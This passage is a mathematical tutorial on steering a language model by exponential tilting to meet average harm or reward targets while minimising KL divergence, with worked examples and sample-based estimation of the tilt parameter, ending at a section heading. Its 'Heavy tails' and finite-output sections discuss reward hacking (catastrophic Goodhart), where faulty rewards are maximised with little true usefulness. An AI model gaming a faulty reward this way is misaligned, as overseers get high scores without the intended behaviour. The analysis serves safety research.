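An exact level suits a requirement that a model can miss by going too high or too low. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' model should mention a female character in half of its texts, so mentioning one in 90% of them would also be a failure. Too little harm is rarely a problem, so a safety requirement should nearly always be an upper limit.

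### Which prompts the average covers

A deployed model answers many different prompts, and a limit on the average has to say which ones it covers. Write u for a prompt and p(x|u) for the base model's distribution over replies to it. The natural problem is to minimise the KL divergence averaged over prompts, subject to a ceiling on the score averaged over prompts and replies. There is one ceiling, so the Lagrange calculation gives one λ. But the probabilities of the replies to each prompt must sum to one separately, so every prompt has its own normaliser:

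q(x|u) = p(x|u) · exp( λS(u, x) − A_u(λ) ).

The minimum cost is λm minus the average of A_u(λ) over prompts.

This differs from tilting the joint distribution of prompts and replies, which would meet part of the target by making risky prompts rarer. A model can't control what people ask it.

Suppose an assistant receives two prompts equally often. One asks for a recipe and leads to a harmful reply 1% of the time. The other asks about combining medicines and leads to a harmful reply 30% of the time. The average harm rate is 15.5%, and the developer wants 5%. The developer can cap the average at 5%, which gives both prompts the same tilt, or cap the rate for each prompt separately at 5%.

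| | Base model | Ceiling on the average | Ceiling on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, recipe | 1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Harm rate, medicines | 30% | 9.7% | 5% |
| Average harm rate | 15.5% | 5% | 3% |
| Tilt parameter λ | 0 | −1.38 for both | 0 and −2.10 |
| Average KL divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.062 | 0.100 |

The shared tilt divides everyone's odds of a harmful reply by about four. People asking for recipes were already fairly safe and become safer. People asking about medicines still receive a harmful reply about one time in ten, and they receive more than 97% of the remaining harmful replies. Under separate ceilings, the risk for people asking about medicines falls to 5%, and the risk for people asking for recipes stays at 1% because it already meets its ceiling.

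The separate ceilings cost more, but mostly because they also lower the average harm rate to 3%. A shared tilt that reached 3% would cost about 0.095 nats, and the two harm rates would be 0.15% and 5.9%. In this example, then, protecting the people with the riskier question costs very little extra once the average is held equal. (Two *exact* targets of 5% would be a bad way to do it. They would raise the harm rate of the recipe prompt to 5% and cost 0.121 nats.)

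The average harm rate under a shared tilt also depends on how often each prompt occurs. If 80% of users asked about medicines, the same tilted model would have an average harm rate of 7.8%, above the 5% ceiling. If each prompt has its own 5% ceiling, the average stays within 5% for any mix of the two. A developer can't set a ceiling for every prompt a real assistant might receive, but can sort prompts into groups, such as medical questions or questions from minors, and give each group its own ceiling and λ.

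Averaging over prompts raises another difficulty when the score comes from human judgments of which of two replies to the same prompt is safer. Adding an arbitrary amount f(u) to the scores of all replies to prompt u would leave every such comparison unchanged, so the data cannot determine f(u). For a given λ, these amounts don't affect the tilt, because they cancel in each prompt's normaliser. But they do affect the average score, and therefore how much the model must change to reach a target of, say, 0.20. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring a given improvement over the base model instead of an absolute level, so that the unknown amounts cancel. However, if the base model is unsafe, the improved model may still be unsafe. Another solution is to use safe/unsafe labels, like those in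 Safe RLHF, which fix a zero point for each prompt.

### Maximising helpfulness under a ceiling on harm

So far the steered model has had no aim except to stay close to the base model. Developers usually want it to improve in some other respect too. Let r(x) be a reward for helpfulness and c(x) a cost for harm, and consider

maximise E_q[r] − β · KL(q||p), subject to E_q[c] ≤ m.

The penalty weight β is the amount of reward that one nat of departure from the base model has to earn. To solve the problem, give the ceiling a multiplier ν ≥ 0, the constraint price. For a fixed ν the expression to maximise is

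E_q[r − νc] − β · KL(q||p) + νm.

The identity from the proof of the tilt, with (r − νc)/β in place of λS, turns this into

β · log E_p[ exp((r − νc)/β) ] − β · KL(q||q_ν) + νm,

where

q_ν(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( (r(x) − νc(x)) / β ).

Only the middle term depends on q, and it is largest, at zero, when q = q_ν. The optimum is again an exponential tilt, now with helpfulness minus priced harm as the score. What remains is a function of one variable:

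D(ν) = β · log E_p[ exp((r − νc)/β) ] + νm.

The right price is the value of ν ≥ 0 that minimises D. With many prompts, the first term becomes an average over them.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this dual to steer a model without retraining it, and derives the slope and curvature of D. The slope is m minus the average harm under q_ν. As with A(λ), the curvature is a variance, here averaged over prompts and divided by β. Average harm therefore never increases as ν rises, and bisection can find the ν at which it equals m. If the slope at ν = 0 is already zero or positive, q_0 meets the ceiling and the optimal ν is 0. The optimal ν is also the rate at which the best achievable objective, reward minus the KL penalty, would rise if the developer loosened the ceiling.

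When the objective includes a reward, whether the ceiling is already met depends on the reward as well as the base model. Suppose a prompt has a harm rate of 5% under the base model, and the reward is 1 for harmful replies and 0 for the rest, because raters find the harmful ones more useful. With β = 0.5, the reward alone adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the log-odds of harm and raises the harm rate to 28%. A ceiling of 5%, which the base model met, now requires a penalty of ν = 1 on harmful replies, which exactly cancels their reward. A ceiling of 2% requires ν ≈ 1.47.

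### Fixing a penalty weight or fixing a level

Ordinary reward fine-tuning sets no ceiling on the average harm score. The developer picks β, maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, and accepts the average that results. If the reward is minus the harm score, the optimum is the tilt with λ = −1/β. In the four-score example, β ≈ 1.66 gives the same distribution as before, with an average of 0.20.

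A developer can also maximise reward while keeping the KL divergence within a fixed budget. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents this version alongside the penalised one. If the developer can choose any distribution, the target, penalty and budget versions are interchangeable for any target that some tilt attains, because the problem is convex and each target corresponds to one penalty weight and one budget. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves, for a related objective based on preferences, that a penalised optimum is also the best model within a budget equal to its own divergence, and that every budget has some penalty weight that yields its optimum.

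The difference appears when something changes. Suppose the developer releases a new base model whose probabilities for scores 0 to 3 are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, with an average of 0.75, and keeps the old setting:

| Setting kept from the old model | λ | New average score | KL(q\|\|p), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target level 0.20 | −1.20 | 0.20 | 0.262 |
| Penalty weight β = 1.66 | −0.60 | 0.39 | 0.098 |
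| KL budget 0.058 nats | −0.44 | 0.47 | 0.058 |

A fixed penalty weight holds the trade-off between harm and divergence constant but lets the harm level vary. It also keeps tilting a model that already meets its harm ceiling, to the detriment of everything else the model does. A fixed multiplier ν on harm has the same weakness. In the example above, ν = 1.47 gave a harm rate of 2% from a base rate of 5%, but it would give 4.1% from a base rate of 10%.

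Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, partly on mathematical grounds. With the right coefficient, a penalty gives the same solution as a constraint when the problem is convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Their smallest counterexample is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. Above 1, it jumps to x = 0, far inside the limit. No coefficient gives the constrained solution, which lies between the two.

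They also trained a classifier under a requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The largest coefficient that fell short reached 54%, and the next one up reached at least 75%. An alternative that adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it while the model violates the requirement, hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked, so the experiment mostly shows how much searching a fixed penalty can require. This is a weaker objection to exponential tilting, where a developer can compute λ from samples before training anything.

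Their argument about accountability is more persuasive. An outsider can check "at most 5% harmful" and can see that changing it to 8% relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no natural threshold, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data.

Even the exchange rate that a penalty sets between reward and KL divergence holds only approximately in a trained network. Guo and colleagues rewarded a small transformer for picking hinted answers in a synthetic task, with a reward of 1 and β = 0.6. The exact optimum adds 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 to the log-odds of the hinted answer, relative to the base model on the same prompt. In one version of the task, 5,000 updates brought the model close to this optimum, reducing the average divergence from it from 0.216 to 0.030 nats.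 But the model's answers to questions without hints also shifted substantially. This stage of training never included such questions, but the same parameters produce both kinds of answers. The mean constraint and the KL penalty cover only the prompts in the average, so neither limits changes on other prompts.

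## Checking that the target can be reached

The proof that the tilt is optimal assumed that some λ gives the target average, but for some targets no such λ exists. Tilting only reweights outputs the base model already produces, so a developer should first check the range of scores among those outputs.

The lower end of this range is the essential minimum, the largest number that the score falls below with probability zero. The upper end is the essential maximum, the smallest number that the score exceeds with probability zero. If the model has finitely many outputs, these are the lowest and highest scores among the outputs it can produce. No distribution with finite KL divergence from the base model can have an average score outside the range.

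For a bounded score, such as a classifier probability, exactly one λ gives each average strictly inside the range of scores the base model produces. Checking the target therefore means finding out whether the base model's outputs sometimes score below it and sometimes above it. The exception is a score that is the same for every output, because tilting then has no effect.

The reachable range depends on the base model as well as on the classifier's scale. In the earlier comparison of probabilities and logits, the scale ran from 0 to 1, but the safest reply was a flat refusal with a score of 0.001. An average of 0.05 was reachable, but no λ gives an average of 0.0005. When a target covers many prompts, the lowest possible average is the average of the individual prompts' minimums. For example, if the base model's replies to a tenth of the prompts all score at least 0.5, no reweighting can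 bring the overall average below 0.05.

### Why a bounded score reaches every target in its range

When S is bounded, exp(λS) is bounded for every λ, so A(λ) is finite. The tilted mean A′(λ) is continuous and, unless the score is constant, strictly increasing. We still need to show that the mean gets arbitrarily close to both ends of the range.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, tilt a generative model of vehicle simulations toward failures, and they prove a bound that settles this point when there is a gap between scores. Suppose that a set of outputs has probability P under the base model, and that each of them scores at least g higher than every output outside the set. For positive λ, the tilted probability of the set is then at least

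1 / ( 1 + ((1 − P)/P) · exp(−λg) ),

which tends to 1 as λ grows. Reversing the sign of the score gives the same bound for lowering the average. In the four-score example, replies that score 0 have probability 0.70 and a gap of 1 from the rest. At λ = −5 the bound guarantees that they make up at least 99.7% of replies. The true share is 99.8%, and the average score is 0.002.

If the scores have no gap, we can compare outputs that score very close to the minimum with outputs that score a little further away. The odds between these two groups still change exponentially with λ, so the average score again approaches the minimum.

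### Which values of λ are allowed

Logits, learned costs and rewards often have no fixed limits. The simplest unbounded case is a score that has a normal distribution under the base model, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(λs) and completing the square gives another bell curve with the same width, centred at μ + λσ². Every target is therefore reachable, with

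λ = (m − μ)/σ² and a KL cost of (m − μ)²/(2σ²).

If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a target of −1 requires λ = −0.5 and gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Shifting the mean by one standard deviation always gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and shifting it by three gives 4.5. The quadratic approximation for small shifts is exact here because tilting doesn't change the variance.

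Other unbounded scores allow only some values of λ. If very high scores are not rare enough, the average of exp(λS) is infinite for large λ, and we can't rescale the weights to sum to one. The values of λ for which A(λ) is finite form an interval containing 0. Khandait and colleagues prove this using Hölder's inequality, which also shows that A is convex. A more elementary argument also shows that these values form an interval. For any λ between two allowed values, exp(λs) is at most the sum of the exponentials at those two values, so its average is finite. Khandait and colleagues write the interval as open "for simplicity" but note that it may contain its endpoints. Whether it does can determine which targets are reachable.

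Lowering the average of a harm score that is never negative avoids these difficulties. For negative λ, exp(λS) is at most 1, so every negative λ is allowed and some tilt reaches each average between the minimum and the base mean. The difficulties arise when the developer pushes the average in a direction where the score is unbounded, for example by raising a reward with no upper bound or lowering a penalty with no lower bound.

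### Targets at the end of the range

Suppose the developer in the four-score example wants an average of exactly 0. Every reply must then score 0, but any finite tilt leaves some probability on the other scores. As λ goes to minus infinity, the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on a score of 0. This limit meets the target, and its KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.70 ≈ 0.357 nats. It is the unique closest distribution that meets the target, because any other distribution over score-0 replies has a KL divergence of 0.357 nats plus its divergence from this limit.

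If the base model produces the minimum score with probability P > 0, reaching that minimum requires a KL divergence of −ln P nats from the base model. The solution is a filter that keeps only outputs with the minimum score. Smith and colleagues describe conditional generation, in which a model produces only members of some class, as this kind of limit. This solution may be undesirable. With the classifier probabilities above, refusals made up 30% of replies and had the lowest score, so a target of 0.001 gives a model that always refuses, with a KL divergence of 1.20 nats.

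A target equal to the minimum score has no solution if the base model produces that score with probability zero. For example, if the base model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, an average of 0 would require every output to score exactly 0, which would make the KL divergence infinite. Targets slightly above 0 are reachable, and a small target m requires a KL divergence of about ln(1/m) − 1 nats. This is about 3.6 nats for an average of 0.01 and 5.9 for 0.001, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3.

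### Regular and steep families

For an unbounded score, two properties of the allowed interval decide whether the tilts reach every target strictly inside the range. The family of tilts is *regular* if the interval is open, which means that it contains none of its finite endpoints. The family is *steep* if the tilted mean goes to plus or minus infinity as λ approaches any finite endpoint from inside the interval. (Both definitions assume that the interval is more than a single point.)

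Every regular family is steep. If a finite endpoint is not allowed, A(λ) goes to infinity as λ approaches it. Since A is convex and goes to infinity over a finite distance, its slope, which is the tilted mean, must go to infinity too.

The developer needs the family to be steep. If the interval has no finite end, the tilted mean approaches the end of the score's range, as it does for bounded scores. If the interval has a finite end, a steep family's mean goes to infinity. In both cases, the mean passes through every value in between. If the family is not steep, the mean stops at a finite value, and no tilt reaches an average beyond it, even though the model still produces scores there.

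Three similar densities on x ≥ 1 show the difference:

| Base density proportional to | Allowed λ | Type of family | Reachable averages | λ for an average of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x)/x | λ < 1 | regular | all above 1 | 0.75 |
| exp(−x)/x² | λ ≤ 1 | steep, not regular | all above 1 | 0.95 |
| exp(−x)/x³ | λ ≤ 1 | not steep | above 1, up to 2 | none |

For the third density, the base mean is about 1.35. At λ = 1, the tilt cancels the exponential and leaves the density 2/x³, which has a mean of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.483 nats from the base. For any larger λ the normaliser is infinite, so no tilt has a mean above 2.

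Other distributions do average 3, so we can still ask for the smallest KL divergence among them. Applying the identity from the proof of the tilt at λ = 1 gives, for any distribution q with mean m,

KL(q||p) = KL(q||q₁) + m − 1.517,

where q₁ is the tilt at λ = 1. For m = 3, the divergence can't be below 1.483 nats. It would equal 1.483 only if q were q₁, but q₁ has a mean of 2.

Distributions with mean 3 can nevertheless come as close to this value as we like. We can sample from q₁ most of the time and otherwise from q₁ conditioned on a score above some threshold. With a threshold of 100, making 0.5% of the draws from the conditioned distribution raises the average to 3, and the total divergence is 1.498 nats. With a threshold of 10,000, the share is only 0.005% and the divergence is 1.4834 nats. The divergence keeps falling as the threshold rises, but no distribution attains the minimum.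 Optimising the model for this target would push it toward an average score of 2 on almost all outputs, with increasingly rare outputs that have increasingly large scores.

### Heavy tails

The density 2/x³ has a heavy tail, which is why raising its average took so little KL divergence. A score has a heavy upper tail if P(S > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that exp(ax) · P(S > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every a > 0. The average of exp(λS) is at least exp(λx) · P(S > x) for every x. If the tail is heavy, this average is infinite for every positive λ, so no tilt can raise the average score.

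Yet when a distribution is heavy-tailed, its average can be raised with almost no KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and for any M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

Their construction starts with a high threshold t and a constant c. It multiplies the probabilities of all scores above t by a common factor so that they total c/t, and scales down the remaining probabilities to total 1 − c/t. This moves probability of about c/t to scores above t, which raises the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is

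(1 − c/t) · log( (1 − c/t) / P(S ≤ t) ) + (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(S > t) ).

As t grows, the first term goes to zero. Once t exceeds c, the second term is at most (c/t) · (−log P(S > t)). For a heavy tail and any a > 0, −log P(S > t) is eventually less than a·t, so the second term is eventually less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the second term also goes to zero. The argument fails for an exponential tail, P(S > t) = exp(−t/τ), because the second term then tends to c/τ.

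Take a base distribution with P(S > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5. This construction can raise the mean to 10 at the following costs:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.57% | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.057% | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00057% | 0.00016 |

The same method works for a mean of 10,000, so the KL divergence says almost nothing about how far the average has moved.

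For light-tailed scores, meaning here that some positive λ is allowed, the lower bound on the cost rules this out. Rearranging it gives

E_q[S] ≤ ( KL(q||p) + A(λ) ) / λ

for each allowed λ > 0. A limit on the divergence therefore limits the average too. As the divergence goes to zero, so does any increase in the average, as Kwa and colleagues also prove. For a normal score, the increase is at most σ times the square root of 2 · KL(q||p), so a divergence of 0.02 nats can move the average by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

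The theorem for heavy tails also covers models that generate text one token at a time. If the reward depends only on the finished text, we can reweight whole texts as above and then compute the next-token probabilities that the new distribution implies. A model with those probabilities samples texts from the reweighted distribution, and the sum of its per-token divergences equals, on average, the divergence between the two distributions over texts.

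Kwa and colleagues use this result to ask whether a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward. They write the learned reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and true usefulness has a light one, some models have a very high average reward, a KL divergence near zero and almost the same true usefulness as the base model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They don't claim that training must produce such a model, since many models score highly and the training process determines which one results.

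The problem extends beyond KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average usefulness of the remaining outputs returns to the original average as the threshold rises, because a very high reward then nearly always comes from a large error.

### Whether a finite set of outputs helps

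Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a length limit. Such a model can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores are bounded and can't have a heavy tail. Every λ is therefore allowed, and the tilt exists for every target strictly inside the range of scores. Kwa and colleagues accept that bounded scores don't meet the formal definition of heavy-tailed, but they count a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

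Even when a tilt reaches the target, it may not be useful. This can happen in the four-score example if we add a fifth kind of reply, a meaningless string that the base model produces once in a trillion replies and that a faulty classifier scores at −10,000. The base average is still 0.42, and exactly one tilt has an average of 0.20, but its λ is now about −0.0017 instead of −0.602. This tilt produces the meaningless string about once in 46,000 replies and hardly changes anything else. Replies that score 3 fall only from 2% to 1.99% of the total.

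This tilt satisfies every part of the proof. It meets the target exactly, and its KL divergence is 0.00035 nats, far below the original solution's 0.058 nats. It is an extreme case of what Peng and colleagues call safety compensation, because a single reply with an absurdly high safety score offsets thousands of harmful ones.

Whether a real score behaves this way depends on how extreme its errors are and how unlikely the base model is to produce them. Producing a very rare text x a share w of the time adds about w · log(w/p(x)) nats of KL divergence and changes the average score by w times the difference between the text's score and the base model's average. Kwa and colleagues searched for such texts using Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, with Llama 7B-chat as the base model. The best text they found had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the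 time would add 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If the rewards were normally distributed, a tilt with the same KL divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

They also scored 16,000 texts sampled from the chat model, and the rewards looked approximately normal. The rewards of 30,000 strings of random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the plots didn't settle whether it was heavy in the strict sense. This evidence is reassuring about one reward model, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. A light-tailed reward also suggests, without proving, that its error is light-tailed. (How optimised scores behave in practice is a matter for the section on judging the steered model.)

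A safer approach is to limit the score before tilting. In the example, replacing negative scores with 0, as Peng and colleagues do, gives the meaningless string a score of 0 and restores the original tilt. But clipping can also erase meaningful differences between extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where clipping the reward would remove any incentive to consider huge gains or losses. For a harm score, this suggests clipping only at the safe end, where an extremely low value means little, and keeping the differences between severe harms.

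### Several scores at once

A developer may set targets for several scores at once, for example to limit harmful replies without producing more refusals. Each output is then a point whose coordinates are its scores, and a distribution's average scores are a weighted average of these points. The attainable averages therefore fill the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

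Suppose a model's replies to some prompt are 30% harmful, 10% refusals and 60% helpful and harmless. With one flag for harm and another for refusal, the three kinds of reply are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the hull is the triangle between them. A target of 5% harmful and 10% refusals lies inside the triangle, so a tilt can reach it. That tilt has λ ≈ −2.14 on harm and −0.35 on refusal, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.206 nats. Limiting only harm to 5% would give a divergence of 0.201 nats but raise refusals to 13.6%. Keeping refusals at 10% therefore adds less than 0.01 nats.

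A requirement can also be added later. Khalifa and colleagues prove that finding the closest distribution that meets the first requirement, and then the distribution closest to that one that meets both, gives the same answer as imposing both at once. They add that the old tilt parameters can be reused directly in the new solution, but this is too strong if it means that their values stay fixed. In the example, the parameter on harm moves from −2.10 to −2.14 when the refusal target is added, so the old value is only a good starting point.

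Smith and colleagues state the existence condition for several scores: the target must lie in the relative interior of the set of attainable averages. "Relative" matters when this set is flat. Suppose that on another prompt, the model either refuses or gives a harmful answer. The only points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attainable averages form the line segment between them. This segment has no interior within the plane, but its relative interior is everything except the two ends. For bounded scores, the condition is sufficient. (A finite sample can have a smaller hull than the model, so a calculation from samples may fail even when the target is reachable.)

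On this second prompt, the model can reach either 5% harmful replies or 10% refusals, but not both, because the two rates must sum to 100%. Checking each score separately would not reveal this conflict.

The two flags are also redundant, since each determines the other. If the base model gives harmful answers 30% of the time and the target is 5% harmful and 95% refusals, we can set λ to −2.10 on harm and 0 on refusal, or to 0 and +2.10, or to −1.05 and +1.05. All three choices give the same distribution, because only the difference between the parameters affects it. In general, scores are redundant if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is constant over the base model's outputs. The closest distribution is still unique, but infinitely many sets of parameters describe it. Removing one of the redundant scores leaves a unique set.

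Targets on the boundary of the hull need a further step, which Khalifa and colleagues supply for a finite set of outputs. Call a distribution acceptable if it meets all the requirements, and assume that there is at least one. Their support set contains every output to which some acceptable distribution gives positive probability. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · 1[x is in the support set] · exp( λ₁S₁(x) + λ₂S₂(x) + … ),

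where the bracketed factor is 1 for outputs in the support set and 0 for the rest. For their model that always writes about sports and mentions a female character in half of its texts, the support set is the sports texts. The formula first discards all other texts and then tilts what remains until half of it mentions a female character.

The support set can exclude outputs that no requirement mentions. For example, the first prompt has three kinds of reply, and a target could require 5% harmful replies and 95% refusals. These rates add up to 100%, so together the two mean constraints exclude every helpful answer from the support set, as a pointwise ban would. Reaching this target requires a KL divergence of 2.05 nats, about ten times that of the target with 10% refusals.

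Finding the support set of a real language model would require working out which texts some acceptable distribution could produce. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this step. They prove that ordinary tilts can approximate the solution to any precision, with some parameters tending to plus or minus infinity. In practice, they stop at a large finite value. With λ = 20 on the sports flag, for example, the odds of a text about anything else fall by a factor of nearly 500 million.

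## Computing the tilt parameter from samples

In the four-score example we knew the probability of every score. With a real model, the developer has only a sample of outputs and their scores, and the calculation has to use the sample in place of the model. The dual problem becomes

maximise λm − log( (1/N) · Σ exp(λs_i) ),

where s_1, …, s_N are the scores of N outputs drawn independently from the base model. Smith and colleagues point out that this is itself a tilting problem, whose base distribution gives probability 1/N to each sampled output. The earlier results on existence and uniqueness therefore apply to it, with the range of the sampled scores in place of the model's.

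### The procedure

Give each sampled output the weight w_i = exp(λs_i), and let μ(λ) and V(λ) be the mean and variance of the scores under these weights. The slope of the sampled dual is m − μ(λ) and its curvature is −V(λ), so it has a single peak, where the weighted mean equals the target. The procedure is:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them.
2. If the target is a ceiling and the plain average of the scores already meets it, set λ = 0 and go to step 5.
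3. Check that the target lies strictly between the lowest and highest sampled scores.
4. Find the λ at which μ(λ) = m, by bisection or Newton's method.
5. Draw fresh outputs, weight them by exp(λs_i) and compare their weighted mean with the target.

Suppose that a sample of 1,000 replies in the four-score example happens to contain exactly 700, 200, 80 and 20 replies at the four scores. Bisection starts from two values of λ whose means lie on either side of the target, such as −1 and 0, and repeatedly tests the midpoint. It tries −0.5 (mean 0.226), then −0.75 (0.168), then −0.625 (0.195), and after ten halvings the remaining interval is 0.001 wide. Newton's method is faster. It divides the gap m − μ(λ) by the variance V(λ) and adds the result to λ:

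| λ | Weighted mean | Weighted variance | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.420 | 0.524 | −0.420 |
| −0.420 | 0.249 | 0.305 | −0.162 |
| −0.582 | 0.205 | 0.247 | −0.020 |
| −0.602 | 0.200 | 0.241 | under 0.001 |

Newton's method can overshoot badly when the target is far from the base average. To raise a flag's rate from 2% to 50%, the correct λ is 3.89, but the first step from λ = 0 goes to 24.5. The variance there is almost zero, so the next step is enormous. A safe program keeps the two bracketing values from bisection and uses their midpoint whenever a Newton step would leave the bracket. It also subtracts the largest λs_i from every exponent before computing the weights. This prevents overflow and doesn't change the weighted mean, because the common factor cancels.

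Step 5 needs fresh outputs because the search makes the original sample's weighted mean equal the target even if that sample is unrepresentative. Nearly all the computation goes into drawing and scoring outputs. Once the scores are saved, λ can be found for a different target without more sampling.

### Minimising the squared gap instead

Khalifa and colleagues use the same weights but a different objective. They use stochastic gradient descent to minimise (m − μ(λ))², the squared gap between the target m and the weighted mean μ(λ). If the weighted mean can reach the target, the gap is zero at the λ that maximises the sampled dual, so both methods have the same solution.

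The dual is easier to optimise than the squared gap because the dual is concave, while the squared gap is not convex. The slope of the squared gap is the dual's slope multiplied by −2V(λ). Far from the solution, nearly all the weight lies on outputs with the same score, so V(λ) is close to zero and the squared gap is almost flat. In the four-score example at λ = −8, its slope is about 5,000 times smaller than the dual's, and a search that started there would barely move. The dual's maximum, λm − A(λ) computed on the sample, also estimates the KL divergence, which the squared gap cannot do because it is zero at the solution.

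Khalifa and colleagues stop their search when the squared gap falls below 0.01, which allows a gap of almost 0.1. For their target of mentioning a female character in half of all texts, they would accept a λ that gives just over 40%. This tolerance would be too loose for a rare harm. If the base rate is 2% and the target is 0.5%, the gap at λ = 0 is only 0.015, so the search would stop before changing λ.

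### The error in λ

A different sample would give a different λ. The sampled weighted mean differs a little from the true tilted mean, and since the mean changes by V for each unit of λ, the search compensates by moving λ by that difference divided by V. When the developer applies this λ to the real model, the average score misses the target by V times the error in λ, which brings back the original difference. For large N, its standard error (the typical size of the random error) is

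√( E_q[ (S − m)² · q/p ] / N ),

where q is the exact tilt. Dividing by V gives the standard error of λ, which agrees with the formula that Smith and colleagues derive. In the four-score example with 1,000 samples, λ is −0.602 ± 0.048 and the achieved average is 0.200 ± 0.012. Cutting the error in the average to 0.002 would take about 34,000 samples.

For a flag with base rate h, the standard error of λ simplifies to 1/√(N·h·(1 − h)), regardless of the target value. Suppose that 2% of replies are harmful and the developer wants 0.5%. The log-odds rule gives λ ≈ −1.40, and with 1,000 samples the standard error is about 0.23. All of this error comes from estimating the base rate from a sample that contains only about 20 harmful replies, give or take four or five.

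We can carry this error through to the harm rate that the steered model will actually have:

achieved odds = target odds × (true base odds / estimated base odds).

If the sample contains 15 harmful replies, the developer underestimates the base rate, tilts too little and gets a harm rate of 0.67%. With 25 harmful replies, the tilt is too strong and the rate is 0.40%. The achieved rate lies between 0.40% and 0.63% in about two-thirds of samples, and between about 0.32% and 0.78% in 95% of them. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of harmful replies in the sample, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harmful replies, or 5,100 replies in all. A fresh sample of 1,000 replies for step 5 is also too small to distinguish a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6%.

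A developer who treats 0.5% as a ceiling should therefore aim below it. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from λ gives about −1.77 and a typical harm rate of 0.35%, which keeps the true rate under the ceiling about 95% of the time. The KL divergence rises slightly, from 0.008 to 0.011 nats.

These error bars assume that 2λ is also an allowed value of the tilt parameter. This is always true for a bounded score, but may not be for an unbounded one. For the earlier density proportional to exp(−x)/x, an average of 3 requires λ = 0.75, but 2λ = 1.5 is above the limit of 1, so the weights have infinite variance. The estimate still approaches the right value as the sample grows, but the standard-error formula no longer applies.

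### Effective sample size

When the weights are very unequal, a few outputs determine the whole estimate. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single output has nearly all the weight. For the 1,000 replies in the four-score example, the weights sum to 836.8 and their squares sum to 767.7, so the effective sample size is 836.8² / 767.7 ≈ 912, or 91% of the sample.

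Effective sample size is closely related to KL divergence. For large samples, N divided by the effective sample size tends to the average of q/p under q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm, so this ratio is at least exp(KL(q||p)). A developer who wants the equivalent of one output from the tilted model must therefore draw at least about exp(KL) outputs from the base model, and often many more:

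| Tilt | KL(q\|\|p), in nats | Upper limit for 1,000 samples, 1,000 · exp(−KL) | Effective sample size of 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-score example, 0.42 to 0.20 | 0.058 | 944 | 912 |
| Harm flag, 2% to 0.5% | 0.008 | 992 | 989 |
| Harm flag, 2% to 50% | 1.27 | 280 | 78 |
| Harm flag, 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 63 | 4 |

Making a rare harm rarer hardly changes the weights, because most outputs were harmless already. Tilting upward toward rare outputs is much harder. In the last row, 1,000 samples contain one harmful reply on average, and that single reply must carry half of the total weight. Any estimate about the harmful half of the tilted distribution then depends on what one reply happened to say. (Researchers who tilt toward failures in order to study them have to deal with this problem, usually by not sampling from the base model.)

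However, a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate λ. In the second row it is 989 out of 1,000, but the achieved harm rate is still typically off by more than a fifth. This error arises because the sample contains only about 20 harmful replies, and equal weights don't reduce it.

### When the sample cannot reach the target

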